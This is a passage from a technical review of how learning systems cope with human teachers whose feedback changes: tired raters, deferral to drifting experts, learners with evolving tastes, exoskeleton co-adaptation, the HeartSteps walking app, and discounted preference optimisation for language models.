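The midday recovery among trainee radiologists suggests that breaks help. But neither that study nor the labelling studies assigned breaks at random, so they can't show how long a break should be or how many errors it would prevent. Limits on session length are easier to justify, since the last 80 answers in the example were worth so little. Very short sessions also have a drawback, because some people, like worker 54, need a few questions to warm up.

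A designer who keeps the late answers can give them less weight. When raters make independent mistakes, the best weight for each vote is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is that rater's accuracy at the time. The weight is 2.94 for a fresh rater at 95% accuracy and 0.41 for a tired one at 60%, so the fresh rater should outvote seven tired raters who all give the opposite answer.

Estimating p is difficult while it is changing. Twenty checked answers are enough to tell 95% from 60%, but with one check for every 20 questions, collecting them takes 400 questions, twice the length of the session. CIFAR-10H has about 51 labels for each image, so a designer can compare each worker with the others instead, but this isn't possible in preference datasets with one answer per question. Speed is a poor substitute for these checks and comparisons. The Setswana students sped up most between the first and second batches,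 when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most steeply after their speed had levelled off.

Another approach is to choose who answers each question. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025), a master's thesis, describes a system that ranks 30 annotators by past accuracy, mood and fatigue, then sends each question to the top-ranked one. Compared with ranking by past accuracy alone, this reduced labelling errors and, to a lesser extent, improved the model trained on the labels.

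The annotators were simulated, however, and Mortágua had to assume how fatigue works. Each annotator lost 2% in accuracy (4% in a second version) after 50 labels and again after every 20 more. The ranking system used the same rule to predict their accuracy, so it modelled the effect of fatigue perfectly. The result shows that an accurate model of fatigue is useful, but not that anyone could obtain one from real people.

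### Deferring to an expert whose accuracy drifts

In learning to defer, a program answers most questions itself and passes the rest to an expert. The best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the program to be right. Standard methods treat the expert's accuracy as constant over time, so they can defer too rarely when the expert is fresh and too often when the expert is tired. For example, an expert's accuracy might fall from 95% to 60% during a session and average 81%. A system that uses only the average will never defer a question that the program has an 85% chance of getting right, even in the first hour. It will always defer one that the program has a 75% chance of getting right, even when the expert is exhausted.

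The method in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* replaces the average with an estimate that changes over time:

1. A neural network turns each new image into a list of features.
2. A second network, which has a memory of earlier steps, receives these features along with the expert's latest known result, right or wrong.
3. The system produces a score for each possible label and one for deferring.
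4. If the score for deferring is the highest, the expert answers. Otherwise the program gives the label with the highest score.
5. If the expert answered and someone later checks the answer, the result goes into the memory. If not, the previous result stays there.

The researchers trained the system with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of the three CIFAR-10H workers. They then tested it with more simulated answers and with the workers' real answers.

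| Worker | Standard method, simulated answers | New method, simulated answers | Gain with real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 454 (sudden failure) | 90.4% | 93.7% | 3.8 points |
| 1004 (brief lapse) | 91.5% | 93.7% | 1.8 points |
| 54 (gradual changes) | 93.9% | 94.8% | 0.8 points (may be chance) |

These gains depend heavily on training and testing with the same person's pattern. When the researchers withheld all information about whether the expert had been right, accuracy with simulated answers fell by at most 0.36 points. The system had mostly learned when in the session each worker would fail, and a new expert won't have such a record. Knowing whether the expert had been right mattered more when the expert lapsed unexpectedly, but even then it added no more than about 0.6 points for worker 454.

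A test on chest X-rays used the daily variation in the trainee radiologists' performance. The new method raised the system's score from 0.79 to 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the researchers had exaggerated this variation, because at a realistic size it was too small to change any decision about when to defer. A constant estimate of performance may therefore be good enough for experts who decline only slightly.

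The system also learns about the expert only when it defers to them. If it stops deferring to a tired expert, it can't find out that they have recovered unless it occasionally sends them a case to check. An employer could also use the record of each expert's mistakes to monitor staff, a risk the researchers raise themselves.

Zhang and colleagues add that deferring cases to an expert tires the expert. In their system, FALCON, each deferred case adds one to a workload count, and the expert's accuracy depends on that count. Accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. In one setting, it starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and falls towards 50%. Because each decision about whether to defer affects the expert's later accuracy, Zhang and colleagues use reinforcement learning to plan the whole session, with limits on the share of cases the expert handles. The system can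 leave easy cases to the program and save the expert's most accurate period for hard ones.

FALCON outperformed earlier methods on several image datasets, again with simulated experts. These experts start each session fully rested and never recover during it, so the system can't learn when to offer a break.

### A teacher who leaves early

Deferral and weighting deal with worse feedback. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) deals with feedback that stops altogether. It is for tasks where the learner also gets a reward from its surroundings, such as a point for reaching the exit of a maze. The learner keeps two separate estimates for each action. H(s, a) predicts the teacher's feedback, and Q(s, a) predicts the long-run reward from the surroundings. It then picks the action with the highest value of

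α_q · Q(s, a) + α_h · H(s, a).

Both weights start at 1, but α_h shrinks by 0.01% at every step and so halves about every 7,000 steps. Early on, the teacher's feedback steers the learner towards useful actions, so it explores much less at random. Later the learner relies more and more on the reward.

The researchers tested this in a small maze and in a game where a taxi picks up a passenger. A simulated teacher approved of moves that brought the learner closer to its goal, disapproved of the others, and left after 30 rounds. Deep TAMER, which learns only from the teacher, stopped improving at that point. The combined learner kept improving and did better than all the alternatives, including one that never had a teacher.

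The design needs a reward function that works without people, which often doesn't exist for tasks such as writing a good answer. The simulated teacher was also fully accurate until it left, whereas a real one may spend the last half hour pressing keys at random. The weight α_h shrinks on a fixed schedule, regardless of how attentive the teacher is. A teacher who gets careless in the first few minutes still has nearly all of the original influence at that point, while one who is still alert after 30,000 steps has only 5% of it.

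## Teachers who are still learning

Unlike tired teachers, whose feedback gets worse, new teachers improve with time. The Tetris trainer who began punishing a move after noticing that it left a hole still wanted to clear lines, but now understood the move better. A reward model fitted to the trainer's early feedback would reflect a beginner's opinions, and more feedback from that period would only make the model reflect them more precisely.

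The Tetris trainer learned a fact about the task. People also learn about their own tastes. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives the example of a listener who can't know how much they enjoy a genre of music until they have tried it. The listener would have enjoyed the music all along, so their preference hasn't changed. People also learn how the system responds to them. For example, the people teaching Sophie to bake a cake stopped sending messages about particular objects after deciding that these messages didn't work.

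Giles and Chan simulated a person who learned by trial and error to cross a small grid containing a hole and two rewards of unknown size. A program estimated the rewards from the person's behaviour. There were 25 possible combinations, so a blind guess would be right 4% of the time. When the program modelled the person as someone who already knew the grid, it gave the true combination a probability barely above 4%, even after 181 crossings, and the earliest crossings distorted its estimate most.

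### Helping someone discover what they like

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, studied a robot that helps a person who is still learning their own tastes. A multi-armed bandit is the standard problem of finding the best of several slot machines by playing them. Here the machines, or arms, are the options the person could have, such as ways of arranging a desk, and option k gives an average reward μₖ that nobody knows at the start. Each round has three steps:

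1. The person requests an option h, based on the options they have had so far and how rewarding each was.
2. The robot provides an option a, which may differ from the request. It knows all past requests and its own past choices, but it never sees the rewards.
3. The person experiences option a and its reward.

The usual measure of failure is regret, the reward lost by not always having the best option:

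regret after T rounds = Σ (μ* − μₐ),

where μ* is the average reward of the best option, μₐ is that of the option provided, and the sum runs over the T rounds.

If the person already knows their tastes and only makes random slips, the robot can provide whatever they request most often. Chan and colleagues proved that the expected regret then stays below a fixed limit, however long the robot helps. But they proved that the same robot can fail forever with a person who is still learning.

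Suppose a person knows that their old desk arrangement is worth 0.5 a day. A new one is worth 1 on 70% of days and 0 on the rest, so it is better on average. If the person tries the new one once, has a bad day, and always requests whichever option has been best so far, they will never ask for it again. A robot that provides the most frequent request will not correct this mistake, because it will keep providing the old arrangement.

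Now suppose the person is more curious and asks for the new arrangement again about one day in ten. Without the robot's help, they would soon find out that it is better, since two good days would raise its average to two thirds. But the robot has mostly seen requests for the old arrangement, so it treats the exceptions as mistakes and provides the old one every time, helping too early for the person to discover the better option.

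A different robot can help both people. It occasionally provides each option, less and less often over time, and otherwise provides the one requested most often. Chan and colleagues proved that the regret per round then shrinks to zero for anyone who requests the option that has been best so far more often than any other. The drawback is that people sometimes get things they didn't ask for.

### Doing well alone and doing well with help

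Chan and colleagues found that people who learn well alone don't always do best with a robot's help. Their example is a person who repeats the last option if it paid off and switches at random if it didn't. Alone, this person never settles on the best option. But the robot can tell from each request whether the previous option paid off, which is all the information it needs to choose as well as anyone could.

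In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, each round gave a reward of 1 or 0. Always choosing the best option would have produced a total of about 40 on average. The table shows how much a trained robot added to the person's total.

| How the simulated person chose | Robot with the right model of the person | Robot that assumed the person knew their tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat after a success, switch after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
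| Best option so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Each option as often as it seemed likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Options that might turn out well, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the right kind of help, the person who switched after every failure had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best person without help. The near-optimal person did slightly worse with help because the robot was imperfectly trained; it could have avoided this loss by granting every request. Across twelve versions of these people, those whose requests revealed more about the best option had less regret when helped (correlation −0.82).

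This result depends on the robot being able to override requests. When the robot could see the person's choice only by letting it take effect, switching after every failure became less attractive, because the person experienced the results of bad choices. All of these people were simulated, and Chan and colleagues say they don't know what strategy real people use.

### Inferring a goal from someone who is improving

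A beginner's behaviour can reveal preferences that an expert's doesn't. In an example from Giles and Chan, a person chooses between two buttons, each of which gives an apple or a banana with equal probability. An expert knows the buttons are the same and presses either one, which reveals nothing about their taste in fruit. A beginner who presses the left button, gets a banana and then switches to the right one probably wanted an apple. A program can infer this only if it models the person as still learning.

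The simplest way to use a teacher's improvement is to assume that later attempts are better than earlier ones. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) inferred a reward function from attempts ranked from worst to best, and showed that the order of a gradually improving demonstrator's attempts could serve as the ranking. When trained on ranked attempts at video games and simulated robot tasks, their system often scored more than twice as high as the best of those attempts. If the teacher tires and gets worse, assuming that later attempts are better would treat the worst attempts as the best.

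*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a person whose average regret shrinks to zero, such as a film viewer who samples several genres and settles on thrillers. A program that assumes the viewer's latest choice is their favourite will do almost as well as the viewer at finding the best genre. But the paper proves that no program can recover the full reward function of every such person. A viewer who has settled on thrillers has no reason to keep watching comedies and documentaries, so their choices may never show which of these they like better, information a service would need if it ran out of thrillers.

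The system can learn more about the viewer's tastes if the viewer follows the Boltzmann model while their estimates of each genre improve. They still pick a comedy now and then, and how often they do so eventually reveals how much they like comedies.

### Exoskeletons and the people inside them

The clearest measurements of a person and a machine adapting to each other come from exoskeletons, motorised frames that help people walk. The wearer gives feedback involuntarily, through their breathing. An algorithm tries different patterns of assistance, estimates from the wearer's breathing how much energy they use with each one, and moves towards the pattern that requires the least. Zhang, Fiers and colleagues (2017), in *Human-in-the-loop optimization of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, used this method to reduce the energy people used when walking with ankle exoskeletons. But people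 also get better at walking in an exoskeleton while the algorithm tunes it, so a fall in energy use alone doesn't show whether the tuning or the wearer's practice caused it.

Poggensee and Collins (2021), in *How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance*, set out to separate these three contributions. They recruited 15 people who had never worn an exoskeleton and tested each with a generic pattern of assistance, the average of the best settings from a pilot study. The participants then trained for 72 minutes a day, usually for five days, in three groups of five. For the first group, an algorithm resumed tuning the assistance each day where it had stopped the day before. For the second, the algorithm restarted from scratch each day. The third group trained only with the generic pattern.

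The figures below are energy savings compared with wearing the exoskeleton switched off.

| | Generic pattern | Personally tuned pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, all 15 people | 10% | – |
| After training, continued tuning | 31% | 39% |
| After training, generic pattern only | 28% | – |
| After training, tuning restarted daily | 18% | 12% |

In the continued-tuning group, the saving on the generic pattern rose by about 21 percentage points, roughly half of the final 39% saving, even though the pattern never changed. Personal tuning added about 9 points, a little under a quarter, and the rest was there from the start. These shares are rough because each group had only five people. The tuned patterns also gave stronger assistance than the generic one, so a stronger generic pattern might have provided part of the tuning benefit.

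Across all 15 people, energy use came within 5% of its final level after about 109 minutes of assisted walking. This took 218 minutes for people who trained only with the generic pattern and 131 for those with continued tuning, so some variety seems to speed up learning. The group with daily restarts never became as skilled, so too much variety seems to prevent learning, perhaps because people adopt a cautious gait that is tolerable with every pattern but not ideal for any of them.

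An algorithm that tunes assistance to a beginner can set it too weak. Many participants disliked the generic pattern at first and thought it too strong, but were comfortable with it by the end. In the continued-tuning group, the best timing of the push settled within about 40 minutes, but the best strength rose throughout the study, from 0.55 to 0.68 newton-metres per kilogram of body weight, and hadn't levelled off by the last day. If tuning had stopped after the first day, this group would have had the right timing but too little assistance.

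### Later exoskeleton studies

Since then, tuning has sometimes made no measurable difference. In *Human-in-the-loop Optimisation in Robot-assisted Gait Training*, Christou, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025) asked six first-time users to move their legs along a set path while an algorithm tried 70 levels of stiffness over two days. They measured everyone's performance with the tuned settings and with a standard one. The group did significantly better on the second day with all of these settings, but the tuned settings were no better than the standard one. The study was too small, and its participants too variable, to rule out a modest benefit. *The impact of gait pattern personalization*, a pilot study, found a similar result for comfort. Users rated the last trial more comfortable and natural than the first, but rated personalised and standard walking patterns about equally.

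A device can also practise on a simulated person who is still learning. Yuan, Wolf and colleagues did this for a hip exoskeleton in *Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human-Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation* (2026). A simulated body learned to walk, then to carry the switched-off device. Next, the researchers froze the body's policy while the device learned when to push. Finally, both learned together. When the researchers skipped the frozen stage, the device learned to provide almost no help. When they skipped the joint stage, it pushed at full force for most of each step and reversed abruptly.

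Eight adults then walked with the finished device, without any personal tuning. They used 19.7% less energy than with the device switched off and 9.1% less than when not wearing it. The second figure calls for some caution because Yuan and colleagues measured walking without the device twice, before and after the assisted trials, and the two measurements differed by an average of 6.9%. However, the differences went in no consistent direction, and all eight people saved energy. They had practised with the assistance for only ten minutes, so their savings might well have grown with experience.

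### Controlling a device while grading it

An exoskeleton can take feedback from its wearer's breathing, but a user who deliberately rewards or punishes a device has to do so while operating it. Mathewson and Pilarski (2016) tried this, with artificial limbs in mind, in *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent*. A participant wore an armband that picked up electrical signals from his forearm muscles. He flexed and relaxed his wrist to signal how a small robot's arm should move, and pressed keys to reward or punish the robot as it learned to follow a target movement.

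The robot learned worst when the key presses were its only reward. Adding them to an automatic reward for staying near the target seemed to help, but the evidence is weak because there was only one participant. Mathewson and Pilarski report that doing both jobs demanded a lot of attention, and that distraction or confusion could make the feedback inconsistent.

New users of robotic arms controlled by muscle signals often can't produce clear signals yet, so when the arm makes a wrong movement, either the signal or the robot's policy may be at fault. If the user punishes the robot for a mistake caused by an unclear signal, it learns to avoid a movement that may have been a correct response to that signal.

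### Remedies and their costs

The most common remedy is to let people get used to the task before data collection begins. The simulations by Giles and Chan support this, because early demonstrations misled their program most. Such practice is different from teaching raters to answer as a preference model assumes. It can take a long time. The full study by Poggensee and Collins took about 29 hours of laboratory time per person. If people typically need 109 minutes of practice, many exoskeleton studies have tested beginners. Discarding the practice period also discards changes in behaviour that can reveal what someone wants, as with the apples and bananas.

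A designer can also slow the system down so that people have time to adapt before it evaluates a setting. In the ankle study, the algorithm tested seven new patterns in each round, at two minutes each. Giving people 109 minutes with every pattern would have lengthened each round from 14 minutes to nearly 13 hours. The actual increase would be smaller, since skill with one pattern carries over to similar ones, but people would still have to put up with poor settings for longer.

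Measuring an old setting again is less demanding. Suppose a standard setting saves 10% on the first day and a new one saves 33% on the fifth, so the new one looks 23 points better. If the standard setting saves 30% when measured again on the fifth day, 20 of those points came from changes in the wearer. Poggensee and Collins repeated the generic pattern at the start of every 18-minute round, and these repeats took up 11% of the training time. The comparison can still be unfair to the new setting because the wearer has had more practice with the old one.

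The remaining option is to model the person as someone who is learning, which requires assumptions about how they learn. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024), for example, assumes that the observer knows the rule the person learns by and how fast they improve. Nobody has this knowledge for exoskeleton wearers. According to *Identifying the Key Biomechanical Features of Movement Adaptation during Exoskeleton-Assisted Locomotion* (2026), researchers don't yet understand well what drives a wearer's adaptation or where it ends up.

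A rough model of how the teacher learns may be enough. In Giles and Chan's grid, a program with one detail of the learning rule wrong still usually did much better than one that ignored learning. Chan and colleagues' results were more mixed. A robot built for near-optimal people lowered the totals of nearly every other type of person. A robot built for people who usually choose the option that has done best so far, and occasionally choose at random, helped every type except the near-optimal one, because that person needed no help.

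## Preferences that change and models that follow them

A teacher's preferences can still change after they have mastered the task. Rest won't reverse this change, so the learner has to adapt to the new preferences. How it should adapt depends on the kind of change, because a method that suits one kind can fail badly with another.

### Four patterns of change

Suppose an assistant plans someone's dinners and gets a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each one. The user loves curry but is sick of it by the fourth night in a row, then wants it again after a week without it. This is habituation with recovery. The user also eats a little less meat every month, which is gradual drift. When a doctor tells them they have a nut allergy, a dozen favourite recipes become unacceptable at once, which is a sudden change. The user also wants soup in cold weather and salad in hot weather. This is a context-dependent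 need, and strictly speaking the preference never changes, because the same rule holds all year.

An assistant built for drift gives recent answers more weight than old ones, which works well for the meat. But after the fourth curry it concludes that the user has gone off curry and stops serving it, so it never finds out that the appetite came back. It also forgets over the summer that the user likes soup and has to relearn this every winter. It responds too slowly to the allergy, because a few new answers have to outweigh years of praise for peanut noodles. It should discard the old answers about nuts at once, but discarding the old answers about curry after one badly received meal would be an overreaction.

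Each pattern therefore requires the assistant to keep track of something different. For habituation, it needs to know when it last served each dish. For drift it needs the age of each answer, for a sudden change the date of the break, and for soup the weather. (It also has to tell all of these from plain inconsistency, which usually takes repeated questions.)

### Rewards that recover with rest

In the standard bandit problem, each option has a fixed average reward. Pike-Burke and Grünewälder (2019), in *Recovering Bandits*, instead let an option's average reward depend on how long ago the learner last chose it. *Offline Planning and Online Learning under Recovering Rewards* (2021) also assumes that a longer wait never lowers an option's average reward.

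For example, suppose a curry is worth 4 if the user had one yesterday, 7 if the last one was two days ago and 9 after three days or more. Pasta is always worth 5. An assistant that serves whichever dish is worth more tonight will alternate between curry (7) and pasta (5), for an average of 6. If it waits one more night before each curry, the values are 9, 5 and 5, for an average of 6.33. To get the higher average, the assistant has to plan ahead and sometimes serve the dish that is worth less that night.

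The assistant also has more to learn than in the standard problem, because each dish now has a curve of rewards instead of a single average. Pike-Burke and Grünewälder estimate these curves with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that can build in the assumption that similar waits give similar rewards. Data from a five-day wait then also improves the estimate for a six-day wait.

The time since the last serving doesn't fully determine how bored someone is with a dish. Someone who had curry last night after a month without it is less bored than someone who has had it four nights running, although both had it one day ago. Cobot's User O, who disliked several roll calls in a row, is a similar case. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) uses a satiation level that rises and falls with some random variation, and the learner has to estimate how it changes. In a simple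 model of this kind, satiation loses a fixed share of its value each day and goes up by one with each serving, and the reward falls as satiation rises.

### HeartSteps

HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests short walks, tracks real people in a similar way. A wristband counts users' steps, so they give feedback without meaning to, as exoskeleton wearers do.

In the first trial, 37 healthy but inactive adults used the app for 42 days. Five times a day, it had a 30% chance of sending a walking suggestion. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) reports strong evidence that suggestions had less effect on activity the longer people had been in the study. Suggestions also seemed to work less well on people who had recently received a lot of them.

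Liao and colleagues then designed a version that learns when to send a suggestion, for people with mildly raised blood pressure. It has five decision times a day, about two and a half hours apart: the morning commute, midday, mid-afternoon, the evening commute and after dinner. At each one, the app goes through these steps:

1. It checks whether a suggestion would be appropriate. If the person seems to be driving, it sends nothing.
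2. It updates a number called the dosage, X, which tracks recent prompts. The new X is 0.95 times the old one, plus 1 if the app has sent any suggestion since the last decision time.
3. It estimates the immediate benefit of a suggestion, measured as the increase in the logarithm of the person's step count over the next 30 minutes. This estimate depends on the dosage, the person's location and how regular their activity has been at that time of day.
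4. It estimates the delayed cost, η(X), which is the discounted future reward it expects if it sends nothing now, minus what it expects if it sends a suggestion.
5. It calculates the probability that the benefit is greater than the cost and sends the suggestion with that probability, but never with less than 10% or more than 80%.

A prompt's contribution to the dosage halves after about 14 decision times, or just under three days. If the app sent a suggestion at every decision time, the dosage would climb towards 20, and a week without prompts would then reduce it by 83%.

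A high dosage makes another prompt less likely by raising the delayed harm of prompting and lowering its estimated benefit. Suppose the app estimates the benefit at 0.3, which means about 35% more steps, with a standard error of 0.2. If the delayed harm is 0.1, the probability that the benefit exceeds it is 84%, so the app sends the suggestion with probability 80%, the maximum allowed. If a high dosage has raised the harm to 0.4, the probability that the benefit exceeds it falls to 31%. If the dosage has also lowered the estimated benefit to 0.2, that probability is only 16%.

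With the 10% minimum, the app still tries an occasional suggestion even with someone who seems tired of them. Without it, the app could make the same mistake as the assistant that stopped serving curry.

### Results from the trials

Liao and colleagues first tested the algorithm on 37 simulated people based on data from the first trial. For 29 of them, it earned more reward than a standard algorithm that considers only the next half hour. However, the two algorithms also handled changes in people's ordinary activity differently, so dosage may not explain the whole gain. The simulation also modelled people's responses to dosage with the same kind of formula that the algorithm used.

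Eight people then joined a pilot. In the half hour after each decision time, they averaged 125 more steps than in the week before they installed the app. The pilot had no control group, and the app had other features, such as weekly planning, so better timing may not explain the increase.

The pilot also showed that the dosage variable worked too slowly. One participant responded strongly to suggestions and received many of them. The response began to weaken around 10 July, but the app didn't really start sending fewer suggestions until 16 July, about 30 decision times later. Another participant still had a 20 to 40% chance of getting a suggestion after the app's estimate of the benefit had fallen below zero. Liao and colleagues were revising the algorithm to address both problems.

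In the original design, the app updated its estimate of the delayed negative effects of prompts every night for each person. According to *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), the version used in the second and third trials had a single estimate of long-term effects, based on data from everyone in the first trial. One person provides only a few noisy observations a day, so a personal estimate would have been erratic. But the fixed estimate came from healthy adults, and the app applied it to patients who might have tired of prompts faster or slower than those adults did.

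The second, third and fourth trials ran between January 2019 and October 2022. They had 59, 60 and 79 participants, who took part for six, nine and twelve months respectively, according to *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026). Work based on these trials has concentrated on designing and testing algorithms, so it isn't yet clear whether the learned timing made people walk more. Even showing that the app learned different things about different people is hard, because its random choices alone can create differences. *Did we personalize?* (2023) uses repeated simulations to check whether chance could explain such differences in data from 91 HeartSteps users.

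Daily habits also changed between trials. People in the second and third trials, in Seattle, were most active in the early afternoon. In the fourth, in Southern California after the start of the pandemic, activity peaked in the early morning and again in the late afternoon. Xu and colleagues suggest that hybrid work may explain the new pattern, although the participants and region also differed. To test algorithms before each new trial, the team built a simulator that learns ordinary walking patterns from about 1,500 people with activity trackers, then adjusts to earlier trials and to what experts expect of the next group.

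A much larger trial of a different system, with 7,711 people, does have a control group. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* gives average daily steps for each group before the trial and in each of its two months. Relative to the control group, people whose prompts came from a reinforcement learning algorithm gained 286 steps a day in the first month and 201 in the second. The groups with random or fixed prompts gained between 49 and 77. The learning system's advantage could have shrunk because people temporarily habituated to the prompts or because the novelty wore off permanently. A planned pause in the prompts could distinguish between these explanations, because people's response would recover after the pause only if the habituation was temporary.

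The next HeartSteps trial, ADAPT, was due to start in autumn 2026 with 75 people for 36 weeks, so full results can't arrive before mid-2027. It replaces step counts with a weekly survey of how people feel about being active. Gazi, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* that recent evidence ties long-term exercise more closely to these feelings than to short bursts of activity.

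Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* how the ADAPT algorithm will model benefit and burden separately. A good suggestion may make someone look forward to a walk, which improves that week's survey score. A badly timed one may make the app seem less useful, which lowers the score a week later. An algorithm that used only the next score would capture the benefit but miss the later drop. ADAPT therefore also tracks signs of burden, such as a person opening the app less often, not wearing the tracker or skipping surveys. These signs could distinguish a person who is fed up after three prompts from one who is happy after ten, which a count of prompts can't do.

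### Forgetting old answers

HeartSteps expects a person's response to recover, so it keeps all of its old data on how they respond. When the person's wants drift, some of the old data become misleading. The simplest remedy is to give each answer less weight as it ages. If Pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the choice the person actually made in answer i, the learner minimises

L = Σ γ^(ageᵢ) · (−log Pᵢ).

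Here age is the number of newer answers, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, this is the ordinary method of fitting a reward model. (The discount in reinforcement learning reduces the weight of future rewards, while this one reduces the weight of past evidence.)

With a discount of 0.95 per label, a label loses half its weight after about 14 newer ones. The weights of all the labels, 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …, add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, which is the learner's effective memory. Even thousands of answers count for no more than 20 new ones.

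A learner with a shorter memory adapts to changing preferences faster but is more affected by chance variation in the user's answers. Suppose a user picks A over B 70% of the time, then suddenly switches to picking B 70% of the time. The learner favours whichever option has the larger weighted share of the answers.

| Discount per label | Effective memory | New labels before B takes the lead, on average | Chance of favouring the wrong option when nothing is changing |
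|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 labels | 4 | About 10% |
| 0.95 | 20 labels | 14 | Under 1% |
| 0.99 | 100 labels | 69 | Almost zero |

No single discount is best for every user. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* discusses the general problem as the stability–plasticity dilemma, in which a learner has to keep what it knows while learning new things.

The designer also has to decide whether labels age as new ones arrive or as calendar time passes. If they age only as new ones arrive, a user's old labels keep their full weight during a month away, even if the user's tastes have changed. If they age with calendar time, the old labels lose weight during the absence even though the learner has received no new information. Either way, the learner may lose preferences that are stable but seldom come up, such as how the user wants it to handle a medical emergency.

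Forgetting is also risky if the recent answers are worse than the old ones. In the earlier example, the tired rater's last 80 answers carried almost no information. A discount of 0.95 per label would give those answers 98% of the weight, so the learner would mostly ignore the rater's earlier, better answers.

### Preference drift in language models

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, applied this kind of forgetting to language models. They started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on people's comparisons without first building a separate reward model. Suppose a person preferred answer a to answer b. DPO calculates

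h = τ · [ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) − ln(π(b)/π₀(b))],

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave to it, and τ is a constant. The number h is positive if training has made a more likely relative to b. DPO then puts h in the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the difference in reward, so the loss for that comparison is

−ln(1 / (1 + exp(−h))).

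Minimising this loss makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Standard DPO gives every comparison the same weight, whatever its age. In non-stationary DPO, Son and colleagues multiply each comparison's loss by γ^(T − t − 1), where t is the time step in which the person made the comparison and T is the present. Comparisons from the latest step have a weight of 1.

The effect can be large. Suppose a dataset covers 100 time steps, with the same number of comparisons at each step, and preferences change at step 81. The new preferences make up 20% of the data, so standard DPO mostly learns the old ones. With γ = 0.95, that 20% gets 65% of the weight.

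Son and colleagues tested the new method on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. In one experiment, they labelled 10,000 pairs of answers, using one reward model before the change in preferences and a different one after it. When the two reward models disagreed on most of the pairs and the change was recent, the new method was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than standard methods at predicting current preferences. When there was no change, it matched standard DPO.

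Another experiment used survey answers from different countries to simulate preferences that moved step by step from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The new method's accuracy was above 60%, compared with about 55% for the standard methods. Adding the time step to the prompt, so that the model could in principle work out the trend, made no meaningful difference.

These results depend on a designer choosing a suitable discount, γ. In a third experiment, Son and colleagues set γ with a formula that used the date of the change, which a designer wouldn't normally know. But in a simpler simulation, any discount from 0.5 to 0.9 gave similar final accuracy.

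They also proved a limit on how much reward the method loses compared with the best policy for today's preferences. The proof assumes a simple kind of model, a similar number of comparisons in every time step, and a known limit B on the total amount of drift. Leaving out some terms, the loss is at most proportional to

√B / n^(1/4),

where n is the number of comparisons. If B stays the same, halving this limit takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times for standard methods when preferences are stable. And if people keep changing at a steady pace, B grows along with n, and the formula no longer promises any improvement from more data.

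All of the drift in these experiments was artificial. People's opinions don't move in a straight line from the American average to the Brazilian one, and a change in a reward model isn't like a change in a person's preferences. The experiments show that discounting older labels works when the newer ones are the right ones to follow.

### Adapting from a few recent examples

Retraining a language model whenever a user changes their mind would be slow and expensive. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* describes a reward model that takes a handful of a person's comparisons as part of its input and predicts their next choice without retraining. In the version the paper analyses, the model represents each comparison by how the two options differ and which one the person chose. It averages these representations, then uses a conversion learned from many other people to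 turn the average into a reward function for this person.

Such a model can't adapt to everyone from choices alone because no fixed conversion of the kind in the paper is right for both mild and strong preferences. The average levels off as preferences get stronger.

The average also weights all the examples equally, so a user who changed their mind halfway through would look undecided. With fewer examples, the model follows a change faster but has less evidence, as with a discount.

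### Asking first and accepting corrections

An assistant that talks to its user can simply ask what they want. Liang, Kruk and colleagues at Meta and two universities built such an agent, a program that carries out tasks for a user and keeps written notes on their preferences. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Before acting, the agent looks for relevant notes. If it finds none and the request is ambiguous, it asks, for example, which drink the user prefers. It saves the answer.
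2. It acts on the request, its notes and the answer.
3. If the user corrects it afterwards, it rewrites the closest existing note or, if none is similar enough, adds a new one.

The agent was tested on household tasks, such as fetching a drink, and on online shopping. After it had learned each user's preferences, these were replaced with new ones and it could learn again. The table shows its success rate in each phase on new tasks, for which it could rely only on its notes.

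| Agent | Household, original preferences | Household, new preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, new preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 32% | 45% | 28% | 27% |
| Asks before acting | 54% | 36% | 34% | 56% |
| Accepts corrections afterwards | 68% | 68% | 39% | 67% |
| Does both | 71% | 69% | 41% | 70% |

In the household tasks, the agent that only asked questions did worse after the change than an agent with no notes at all. Once it had written down that a user liked Coke, it treated a request for their favourite drink as unambiguous and stopped asking, and nothing in its procedure could reveal that the note was now wrong. In the shopping tasks, the agent that only asked questions improved after the change, but it still did worse than the two that accepted corrections.

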